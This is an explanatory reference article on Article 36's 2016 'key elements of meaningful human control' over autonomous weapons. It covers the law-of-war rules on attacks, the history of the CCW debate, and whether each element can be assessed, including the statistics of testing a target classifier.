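# Article 36's key elements of meaningful human control: what they require, who adopted them and whether they can be assessed

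## Autonomous weapons, attacks in the law of war, and the organisation Article 36

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons, under which a person must have real control over each attack, however much of the work a machine does. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the phrase. In an April 2016 background paper for diplomats, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 listed four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability. How much these elements add depends on what an autonomous weapon is and what the law of war already requires of the people who use one.

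### What an autonomous weapon system is

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, and several states understand the term this way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon fires when sensor readings from its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, match a "target profile". This profile is a general description, in sensor data, of the kind of thing the weapon's users want to hit.

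An anti-vehicle mine is one of the simplest examples of an autonomous weapon. A soldier buries it in a road and arms it, and it explodes when enough weight presses on it. Weight is its entire target profile, so a loaded bus can set it off as well as a tank. The soldier chose the spot but does not know which vehicle will come or when. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It puts close-in weapon systems (fast guns that shoot down missiles at short range) in the same class, along with certain loitering munitions, which stay in the air over an area before they strike. None of these needs artificial intelligence, though some may use it. The definition excludes drones that steer themselves but strike only targets a person has picked, and software that only helps a commander decide.

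Armed forces have so far tightly restricted how they use most of these weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC is concerned about a trend towards swarms, more kinds of target and offensive use in less controlled places.

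Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin 2016) compares two official definitions ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). A 2012 United States directive comes close to the ICRC's wording. A 2011 British doctrine note reserved "autonomous" for machines with a human level of understanding of their situation and called everything else automated. No weapon met the British definition at the time, but the Phalanx, a close-in gun already in service, meets the ICRC's. The ICRC's wider definition is more useful here because it covers weapons whose record people can examine.

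### Why a person "in the loop" does not settle who is in control

These systems are often classified by the human's role. Boulanin uses three labels from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, the machine uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

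The labels describe where a person stands in the sequence of events, but not what that person knows or has time to do. Suppose an operator sees a box appear around a grey shape on her screen, followed by a prompt to fire. With only a few seconds and no other source of information, she presses the button. She is in the loop by definition, since the weapon could not have fired without her, but she has contributed hardly anything except a short delay. Article 36 made this case one of its two premises, holding that pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense.

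Conversely, a ship's crew that switches on its missile-defence gun in an empty stretch of sea has fairly tightly limited what the gun can hit, even though nobody approves each burst. The crew may well have more control than the operator at the screen. The two cases differ in the information and time available and in the limits people have put on the machine, none of which the loop vocabulary describes.

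### Attacks and the people who must judge them

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it.

The rules apply to each attack. Article 49 of the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Firing a defensive gun at the adversary is therefore an attack in the legal sense, just as bombing is.

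If a commander wants to destroy a lorry depot at the edge of a town, the principle of distinction (article 48) requires her side to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under article 52, the depot is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the enemy's army left yesterday and a grocer now uses it, the depot has probably become a civilian object again, though it looks the same from the air. Warships hardly raise this difficulty because they are military by nature, which partly explains why armed forces have been readier to let machines fire at warships than at lorries.

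Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so someone has to estimate them before the attack.

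Article 57 then lists precautions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from launching an attack likely to cause excessive harm. If it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended. The article does not name who must do this, which leaves a gap when nobody is watching the weapon.

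These duties fall on people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of the ICRC's paper, says that machines can carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. If a mine blows up a bus, the person who laid it judged, or failed to judge, what might drive over it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge an attack's lawfulness early, without knowing the exact target, place or moment. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes in the meantime. It thinks this is possible only with strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

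Article 49 sets no outer limit on the size of a single attack. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) accepts that an attack can involve more than one shot, but in the organisation's view it must have bounds in time and space. A weapon that strikes a group of armoured vehicles one after another, in a small area that the commander knows well, seems to be carrying out one attack. That description becomes strained if the same vehicles are spread over a region she knows little about, although the law specifies no distance at which it fails. Article 51 sets a partial limit by prohibiting bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. Outside such places, how large one attack can be remains an open question, and the demand for control over *individual* attacks arose partly from it.

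### Weapon review, and the organisation with the same name

The rules on attacks bind people who are about to use a weapon, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, reports that the parties to the main treaty talks on autonomous weapons agree that this duty of weapon review covers these weapons. She adds that an equivalent duty arguably exists in customary law, which would bind states that never joined the Protocol.

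Each state reviews its own weapons, which critics see as the weakness of the system. In its 2015 statements, Article 36 complained of low compliance, little transparency, no standardisation and no clarity about how to assess the level of human control that a lawful weapon needs. It also asked what guidance a review must give troops to keep them to a weapon's normal, intended use if the reviewer considers only that use. For example, approving a gun to defend a ship against missiles does not approve it for use in a street.

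The organisation took its name from this treaty article. Here, "Article 36" always means the organisation, and "weapon review" means the treaty duty. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had worked together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs, founded the group in Oslo on 21 January 2011 (Article 36, 2011). At first, volunteers did all its work. Nash told UNA-UK, the British United Nations association, that they could find no organisation free to work on whichever weapons issue needed attention. Article 36's *Who we are* lists among its supporters the foreign ministries of Norway, Austria and Ireland, a part of the British government, the AI company DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, and states that the group's work is independent of all of them.

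Article 36 is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The coalition called for a new international instrument to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone fields them (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The key elements therefore come from an advocate in the dispute, which is relevant to how other parties received them but is no reason to dismiss them.

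### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed the matter mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has five protocols on particular weapons, and its parties can add more. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent because the parties agreed on it before such lasers were widely used. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, as Angela Kane wrote for the Carnegie Council.

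UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, a chronology by the United Nations disarmament office, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) supply most of the dates for the early years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | After a report by the UN expert on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, the CCW's parties put autonomous weapons on their agenda. |
| 13–16 May 2014 | France chairs the first informal meeting of experts; 87 states attend. |
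| 13–17 April 2015 | Germany chairs the second; 90 states attend. |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Germany chairs the third; 94 states attend, and Article 36 presents its four key elements. |
| December 2016 | The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. |
| 13–17 November 2017 | The Group meets for the first time, with India in the chair. |

The change of name at the end of 2016, from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts, mattered because the informal meetings had a mandate only to discuss. Earlier Groups of Governmental Experts had led to negotiations on binding protocols, as Article 36 noted with some hope in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016).

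### Two yardsticks

This section covers whether anyone can check each element and whether anyone else adopted it. The criteria for judging both are this reference's own and do not come from Article 36 or the CCW.

An element is *assessable* if it has an observable quantity or fact, a method for observing it, a threshold for "enough", and someone charged with applying that threshold. In a vehicle brake test, the observable is the braking force in proportion to the vehicle's weight, and the method is to run the wheels on rollers that measure the force. Regulations set the minimum, and an authorised inspector passes or fails the vehicle. Without the minimum, the inspector could still measure the force but would have no basis for keeping the vehicle off the road. A threshold can also be non-numerical, such as "no visible leak of brake fluid".

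Weapon review does much worse because, although the state acts as assessor, it has no common method and no threshold for human control, if Article 36's complaints are right. Article 36 conceded that its own list has a similar gap, since each element needs a test of "sufficiency" that the paper does not set. An element without such a test may still be worth having, just as commanders have to apply proportionality even though it has no numerical threshold. But such an element will not settle a disagreement between two governments about whether a weapon is under sufficient control.

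*Uptake* means reuse of the elements by others, and it has three grades. A text counts as explicit citation if it names Article 36 as its source, as shared wording if it repeats the organisation's distinctive words without naming it, and as a parallel idea if it only asks for something similar, such as that commanders understand their weapons. Parallel ideas need caution because everyone in this debate starts from articles 51, 52 and 57, and two lawyers who read the same articles may well make the same demand without having read each other. Even an explicit citation may not reuse the elements themselves. Brehm, for example, cites a 2013 Article 36 memorandum for the view that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, which reuses the phrase but not any list of elements.

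## The demand for meaningful human control and the lists of 2013 to 2016

### A minister's pledge and a doctrine note

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". He had just explained that fully autonomous systems would depend on artificial intelligence for high-level decisions, with results that might not be fully predictable in detail. His ministry had taken a different line in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems. The note described an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, would be "only a small technical step" further. This would be "entirely legal", according to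 the note, if someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles, and that the attack kept to the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire).

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published a few weeks after the pledge, quotes both texts and calls British doctrine confused. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because Lord Astor was announcing what Britain would do, whereas the note gave a view of what the law would allow. But a later government can drop a policy, and if the note was right about the law, only policy prevented Britain from using an aircraft that picks and attacks its own targets. The pledge also did not define "human control". Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to spell out what that meant.

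In March 2012, Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. The 2013 paper made the ban part of a wider proposal, a positive duty in international law to keep every attack under meaningful human control. To write a ban, states must describe the machine they want to ban, which is hard when it does not exist and could take many forms. A duty of control instead sets out what people must do, whatever weapon they use.

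The government gave a fuller account of its pledge in a Commons debate on 17 June 2013. According to Hansard (2013), the record of Parliament's debates, the Labour MP Paul Flynn mentioned a naval weapon already in use that works without human intervention once someone has set its parameters. He asked how that differed from a fully autonomous weapon. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He said nobody needs to press a button each second to fire back when missiles are coming at a ship.

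Article 36 had rejected this answer two months before Burt gave it. The organisation wrote in April that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon whose mission has no human-set parameters, but that setting them is "clearly not sufficient human control". If it were sufficient, every weapon would meet the requirement. Burt's example of ship-mounted anti-missile guns was still a good one, because Article 36 acknowledged that the case for their lawfulness depends on what the operator understands about the sensors and on how far she controls where and for how long the guns operate. The two sides therefore agreed that parameters can amount to control, but differed over which parameters were needed and how tight they had to be. The doctrine note gave no guidance on either question.

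### Why some control, and why more than a button

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes for the CCW meeting of April 2016, sets out the general argument in two premises. Moyes repeated them in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, his Article 36 background paper for the same meeting. The first premise is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that an operator who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without real awareness, is not in control. It follows that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" for that threshold.

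The premise about machines without any human control describes what people think. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum of November 2013, contains an early form of it: no state was likely to argue for a weapon that could roam at will and kill people without reporting back to an operator. In April 2015 the organisation told delegates in Geneva that none of them had argued for one. Readers have to look elsewhere for reasons why such a weapon would be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), for instance, argues that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a human life or the significance of its loss, so leaving the choice to kill to a machine offends against human dignity. Article 36 did not need to defend the premise because no delegate disputed it. But the premise excludes very little, because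 nearly every weapon has someone who switches it on and gives it a mission, and a government that wants to field the weapon can point to that person.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the fire-button premise. In the 2013 version, a person presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information. She could decline to press, but this veto is a poor form of control because she knows nothing that would give her a reason to decline on one occasion and not on another. Her veto would begin to matter if she had a clear picture of the target and a minute to study it, but then the premise would no longer describe her. The premise establishes that a human can be present and still have too little control, but not how much control is enough.

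### The dispute over the word "meaningful"

Human Rights Watch counts at least 27 states that referred to human control at the CCW meeting of 2015, up from at least nine the year before. Several of those that supported the idea worried about its definition. The Czech Republic wanted decisions to end a life to stay under meaningful human control, but said "the challenging part" was to establish what this would entail.

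Moyes replied that the critics had missed the point. He offered four other adjectives (appropriate, effective, sufficient, necessary) and argued that each would be just as vague until states had said which form of control meets it. The same is true of the "appropriate" human judgment that the United States prefers. Article 36 had been flexible about the adjective since its memorandum of May 2014, in which it wrote "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" and listed several more variants. Moyes still preferred "meaningful". He thought "appropriate" depended too much on the context, and "effective" and "sufficient" on outcomes, whereas "meaningful" is general and suggests human meaning instead of something administrative or technical. These advantages are slight, and he did not insist on the word. A few pages later he wrote of tests of "sufficiency".

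He also suspected that some of the criticism came from officials who disliked the formula because states had not invented it. He may have been right, but that does not affect whether the word is vague.

The reply is effective against a government that wants to replace one adjective with another. A government that won't accept any such requirement until it is defined has a better case, and Article 36's answer to it was procedural. In its 2015 statements to the CCW, Article 36 invited those who found the term too vague to press for focused discussions on it. On the same occasion, it also said that it did not see the concept as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons and that it expected the discussion to end in a prohibition. It added that whether a state finds the concept useful "probably depends on whether you want to develop fully autonomous weapons or not". A state that did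 want to develop them therefore had good reason to treat the offer to define the term as an offer to negotiate a ban, and to keep calling the term vague.

Later writers disagree about how much the vagueness matters. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* contains the remark that what "meaningful" means "does not appear to be significant". *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the American military academy, argues that the term has yet to establish a clear and enforceable standard, and finds the 2013 paper's usage confusing. The two judgements are compatible if a phrase needs less precision in a debate than in a rule. A vague phrase can get governments talking about the human side of the problem, as this one clearly had by 2015, but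 it doesn't help an official who has to approve or reject a weapon.

The Lieber article also ties the term to the treaty duty to review weapons. In the 2013 paper, Article 36 based its argument on the rules about attacks. It mentioned British weapon reviews only to point out that reviewers would need to define human involvement if they meant to require it.

### The argument from individual attacks

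Moyes made a legal argument separate from the two premises, neither of which concerns the law. His argument explains why Article 36's formula includes the words "over individual attacks", and its steps are as follows.

1. The law of war addresses human beings, and machines do not apply it.
2. Its rules require a human judgement about each attack, on a specific military objective, in the circumstances of the time.
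3. A machine may therefore not go from one attack to another unless a person has made a new judgement and has some means of acting on it.
4. The law does not fix how large a single attack may be, and autonomous weapons may lead armed forces to treat longer and wider operations as one attack.
5. So unless states require substantial control over each attack, commanders can go on making one judgement per attack while each judgement covers more and more that they know less and less about.

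Moyes complained that diplomats and experts slip into asking whether a weapon will be able to follow the law. In his view, a weapon programmed to strike the heat patterns of armoured vehicles carries out a process rather than following the law, and the commander must anticipate the results when she assesses the attack. He quoted the law professor Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law".

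The British doctrine note described a "controlling system" that would assess proportionality, and it treated the obstacles as matters of artificial intelligence and costly software testing. Article 36 called this naive in 2013. It argued that a person has to make a moral judgement, because no one can explain at what point civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about what to put on each side of the balance. It also made the more ambitious claim that the law draws its force from people who comply although they are free not to. Thomas Nash said much the same in an interview on Article 36's website, arguing that a human being who decides not to kill a civilian is exercising her own will, which gives the rule its power, while a machine that carries out a pre-programmed policy makes no such decision.

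The claim about freedom is the weakest part of the case. A guided missile is not free to break the law either, but nobody thinks missiles weaken the law's authority, because the person who launches one is free. The argument depends only on some person judging each attack.

Moyes's argument has the merit of not depending on what future machines can do. It would still hold if a company built a weapon that told soldiers from civilians better than any soldier could. For the same reason, it will not persuade anyone who judges weapons by the number of civilians they kill. Such a person will ask why human judgement is worth having if it leads to more deaths, and an argument about whom the law addresses does not answer that question.

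The argument that human judgement must cover *each* attack rests on articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I. Moyes infers from their rules on objectives, proportionality and precautions that a machine cannot set its own military objective without human authorisation based on a legal judgement. But he says the law does not straightforwardly put a very narrow constraint on autonomous weapons. One attack may include several strikes, so a weapon that finds each object to strike by itself may still be carrying out an attack that a person has judged.

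The effect of this duty depends on how much military action counts as one attack. Armed forces distinguish three levels of action: the tactical (a particular engagement), the operational (a campaign) and the strategic (the war as a whole). A staff officer who makes one legal judgement about a month of operations across a province may find the expected civilian harm acceptable on balance, even though the month includes strikes that would each have been unlawful if judged singly. Roff and Moyes therefore place the duty at the tactical level and deny that a general's order at a higher level can fulfil it.

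In its 2015 statements, Article 36 named four factors that reduce a user's control over a weapon that detects and strikes its own targets: a longer operating time, a wider operating area, a broader target profile, and surroundings that contain more people and objects matching that profile. One can often use these factors to tell which of two attacks is under less control. For example, a user has more control over a gun that is active for ten minutes over open sea than over the same gun left on for a day near a shipping lane. The factors do not determine how long is too long.

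Article 36 fears that armed forces will stretch the definition of an attack to fit autonomous weapons. This is a forecast, since neither paper of April 2016 names an armed force that has done so. It is a reasonable one, because commanders would have an obvious use for a weapon that can look for targets across a whole region, and calling the search one attack would spare them many judgements. A requirement of meaningful human control would not by itself stop them. Moyes claims only that it would encourage more specific legal assessments, and how strongly it does so depends on what states write into it.

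### Whether existing law is enough

A government can agree with nearly all of this and still see no need for a new rule. If the law already demands human judgement over attacks, states need only obey it. Article 36 (2016), in a separate paper on weapon reviews, reports that several states took roughly this line in Geneva in 2015. They argued that new weapons must comply with existing law, that states must therefore review them, and that this duty covers autonomous weapons like any others. Burt told the Commons that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were "sufficiently robust".

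The Netherlands accepted meaningful human control but denied that the law had to change. In October 2015, two advisory bodies gave its government a report on the need for such control and on whether current law could regulate autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute (2016) documents the government's response. In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint working paper on how weapon reviews work and where they run into difficulty. In a 2019 statement, the Dutch government declared that "the existing legal framework suffices". It wanted meaningful human control to play an important role in weapon reviews, and it asked states to be more open about the results.

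Britain's statements are part of the reply to this position. The 2011 doctrine note found that an aircraft could lawfully attack relying on its own sensors under certain conditions. In 2013 Burt told MPs that such systems would never meet the requirements of the law and that existing law should prevent their development. The same government had thus read the same treaties in two ways within about two years. In April 2013 Article 36 had already argued that if Britain thought fully autonomous weapons unlawful, it should say so and support an instrument that made this explicit. It added that if Britain thought them lawful, it had shown that existing law does not protect the pledge its minister had given.

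Moyes replied more generally in 2016 that requiring a weapon to comply with the law settles little while terms such as "attack" remain open to reinterpretation. In his view, a weapon review cannot solve this problem, because its tests assume a settled meaning of "attack" that the weapon under review may be changing. He also pointed out that the law does not specify how much a commander must know about the surroundings before her judgement counts as informed.

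These replies are convincing against the claim that the law leaves nothing to settle, but less so against the Dutch version. Without a new treaty, a ministry could decide how much control it requires, write that into its weapon reviews and publish the results. But every ministry would then set its own standard, and the ministry keenest on autonomous weapons would presumably set the lowest. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) does, however, consider stronger reviews as one means of putting a requirement into practice.

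The Netherlands later changed its mind about the treaty. It renewed its policy in 2022, and in a 2024 submission it called for a legally binding instrument, preferably a new CCW protocol, that would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law. This prohibition is only a limited success for Article 36's argument, because existing law determines which weapons it covers. The Dutch now also want further regulation of all other autonomous weapons, which is more significant because a government that still thought the old rules sufficient would hardly ask for it.

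### From three items to four

The April 2013 paper contains the first list of what meaningful human control requires. It has three items:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
- *Action.* A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
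- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 left the list open from the start, saying that the requirements "include, but are not necessarily limited to" these three.

Article 36 then dropped the list for a while. Its memoranda of November 2013 and May 2014 consist largely of questions to governments, mostly about weapons that already existed. Their chief example is the sensor-fused weapon, which a soldier fires over an area of known size. Its sensors search that area for something that matches a target profile (the papers call this a "proxy indicator"), such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also match. Article 36 therefore asked which characteristics are acceptable as signs of a target, what else could fit them, and what research states had done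 to find out. It also asked what limits states place on the area and time in which such weapons operate, and by what criteria they judge those limits acceptable.

The 2014 memorandum adds the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a stored target signature and destroys itself if it finds no match. Users can limit its search to a chosen area. In Afghanistan, that limit was not enough to satisfy the rules of engagement, which required a person to monitor each attack until impact.

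Asking about old weapons was somewhat cunning. If a government explained how it kept a sensor-fused shell under control, others could hold its future weapons to that standard, but if it could not explain this, it would have trouble claiming that more complex weapons were safe in its hands.

In April 2015 Article 36 published *Killing by machine*, a short paper on key issues for understanding meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch quotes Article 36 on what control has to cover: "when, where and how weapons are used", what or whom they are used against, and their effects. The conditions under which a person has such control reappeared a year later, in the two papers for the CCW meeting. Moyes drew on material from the briefing with Roff when he prepared the background paper for his own presentation, according to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*.

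| Date | Text | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36, paper on British policy | An open-ended list of three: information, action, accountability |
| November 2013 | Article 36, memorandum for the CCW | No list; questions about target profiles, area and time |
| May 2014 | Article 36, memorandum for the first CCW experts' meeting | No list; much the same questions, with more on existing weapons and on predicting their effects |
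| April 2015 | Article 36, *Killing by machine* | Key issues for understanding meaningful human control |
| April 2016 | Roff and Moyes, briefing paper | Four elements: technology, information, timely action and intervention, accountability |
| April 2016 | Article 36, Moyes's background paper | The same four, with "judgement" added to "action" |

The most visible change in the 2016 list is its new first element, predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The April 2013 list contains no requirements for the technology itself. Article 36 first introduced predictability as a task for the user. In November 2013 it wrote that a small, fixed area and a short time window should let a commander apply the law and assess the risk to civilians. In May 2014 it repeated the sentence but added predicting the weapon's effects as the commander's first task. By 2016 it had made predictability a requirement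 for the technology too, along with reliability and transparency.

The 2013 list contains a forerunner of transparency, a requirement for information on why an object "has been suggested as a target". The word "suggested" shows that Article 36 had in mind a machine that proposes a target to an operator, who needs to know the reasons in order to consider the proposal. In 2016 Moyes asks instead that users understand how the technology works and what types of object it will treat as targets. A commander needs this knowledge when she launches a weapon that will find its targets without further choices from her. The later list fits autonomous weapons, as the ICRC defines them, much better. It is also more permissive in one respect, because it no longer assumes that a person will see each target before the weapon strikes.

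The other two items expanded but did not change in kind. "Action" gained a time limit and the potential for intervention, and accountability extended from the people who carry out the attack to the wider system that produces the weapon and the information.

### A list without a threshold

Roff and Moyes call the four elements "working tools" and say they are not meant to be definitive or exhaustive. They leave several large questions for negotiation, including whether human control can be partly programmed into a machine and how far the limited control that soldiers have over today's weapons should be the norm for future ones. Moyes writes that Article 36 had always presented meaningful human control as a way of structuring a debate, and the organisation calls it "an organising term" in his biography on its website.

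Article 36 deliberately set no threshold. It says that the choice of where to draw the line will be political, and that different governments will favour different lines for their own reasons. Article 36 had no vote in Geneva and could not have settled that question. If it had named a figure in 2016, delegates might well have spent the week attacking the figure.

States have set such a figure before. Human Rights Watch cites the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within one hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The rule is crude, but it limits how long a weapon may operate without human control, and someone could check compliance by timing a mine. One hour would suit few weapons other than drifting mines, which is a fair reason to leave a number out of a general list, but not to leave it out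 of each later rule.

Moyes proposed that states build the list into their definition of the problem by defining lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that operate with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control". Within the broad class of weapons with some autonomy, those that lack the necessary control, whether because of their design or how someone uses them, would be unacceptable. Delegates would not have to agree on how sophisticated a machine must be to count as autonomous, but they could not tell which weapons the definition covers until they agreed how much of each element on the list is necessary.

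## Predictable, reliable and transparent technology

Article 36's 2016 list begins with technology because designers and manufacturers determine much of what a commander can control before she receives a weapon. In its background paper, Article 36 describes a technology as predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways. It is reliable if it is not prone to failure and if its design lets it fail "without causing outcomes that should be avoided". It is transparent if "practical users can understand how it works".

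A technology can have one of these properties and lack another. An old shell that fails to explode one time in ten is unreliable, even though people understand how it works. A chess program that consistently beats its owner is reliable, but the owner cannot predict its next move. A gunner with long experience of a sight may be able to predict how it behaves without knowing why.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as how far one can answer the question of what it will do. The definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones. A gun that always shoots two metres to the left is predictable, and its crew can correct for it. Someone must also be able to foresee the outcome when the system goes into use, so an engineer's ability to show later how the outcome followed from the code is not enough.

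*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, defines transparency more broadly, counting predictability and reliability among its dimensions. A government that promises "transparent" weapons may therefore mean much more than that users will understand them.

### Failing safely

Roff and Moyes note that "all tools break" and ask designers for "graceful degradation", meaning that a malfunctioning system loses its functions in a way that prevents a catastrophe. For example, a mine with a battery-powered fuse stops working when the battery runs down, whereas one with a mechanical fuse can stay armed for decades. Similarly, an engineer can build a loitering munition to disarm itself when its camera fails.

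Safe failure is harder to define for a ship's missile-defence gun. If the gun stops firing whenever its radar picture is doubtful, it is less likely to hit a passing airliner but more likely to leave the crew exposed to a missile. Someone has to rank these outcomes before an engineer can design for safe failure, and neither 2016 paper includes such a ranking.

### A landmine meets the definitions

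An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable, reliable and transparent. Like the anti-vehicle mine, it responds only to weight, a well-made one works nearly every time, and any soldier can understand it. But the soldier who lays it cannot know whether an enemy or a farmer will step on it, or whether that will happen next week or in thirty years. If a farmer does step on it, a more reliable mine is more likely to explode.

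Article 36 dealt with this difficulty under the heading of information rather than technology. The background paper describes predictability as partly a characteristic of the technology but "more fundamentally" of how the technology interacts with the place where it operates. A user may be able to predict what the mine will do when someone steps on it but not whom it will kill in a particular field, which is the prediction the rule of proportionality requires. The ICRC's later proposal to ban unpredictable weapons also concerns effects. Roff and Moyes conclude that designers must supply guidance and constraints on where a weapon may be used, and how well a user can foresee its effects then depends largely on the area and duration of its operation.

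A government could therefore truthfully call a weapon predictable, reliable and transparent even if its users have hardly any idea whom it will kill. This does not refute Article 36, which requires all four elements together. But the technological element excludes few simple weapons and is mainly useful for excluding complicated ones.

### A classifier that passes its trials

Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of photographs to tell armoured vehicles from other vehicles, and an army mounts it in a loitering munition. On the army's range, in clear weather, the program classifies all 300 vehicles correctly. The army then sends the munition to a front where vehicles stand in smoke and snow, under nets and improvised cages, and the program misclassifies a tractor as a tank.

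The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and its training data, rather than a broken part in the munition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists several sources of it, including changes in the surroundings and faults in the platform that carries the program. Another source is a gap in the training data, where examples of some class were too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. Pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles in combat are probably rare, as well as expensive and dangerous to collect.

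Programs for aerial images have this problem in civilian use too. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which uses a search-and-rescue drone as its example, cites recent benchmarks in which even models built for such imagery were inconsistently robust. In war, an opponent will also look for paint, netting or decoys that cause mistakes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says AI-powered weapons risk misclassifying targets in unfamiliar conditions. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems will be prone to failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

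One can at least separate the mine's response from its effects in a given field, but the classifier's response itself depends on the surroundings. Nobody can therefore certify the classifier as predictable in general and leave the commander to consider the surroundings.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Let *p* be the chance that the classifier fails on any one vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300 this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so a weapon that fails one time in a hundred would pass such a test only about one time in twenty. A tester who accepts that risk of error can rule out a failure rate of 1% and every higher rate. In general, she looks for the *p* at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

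(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate; the true rate may be far lower. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact numbers of failure-free trials needed: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. An army needs about 30,000 to support "below 1 in 10,000".

Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) lists the trials required to show, at 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. By the same method, showing at 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials with no failures and about 470 with one.

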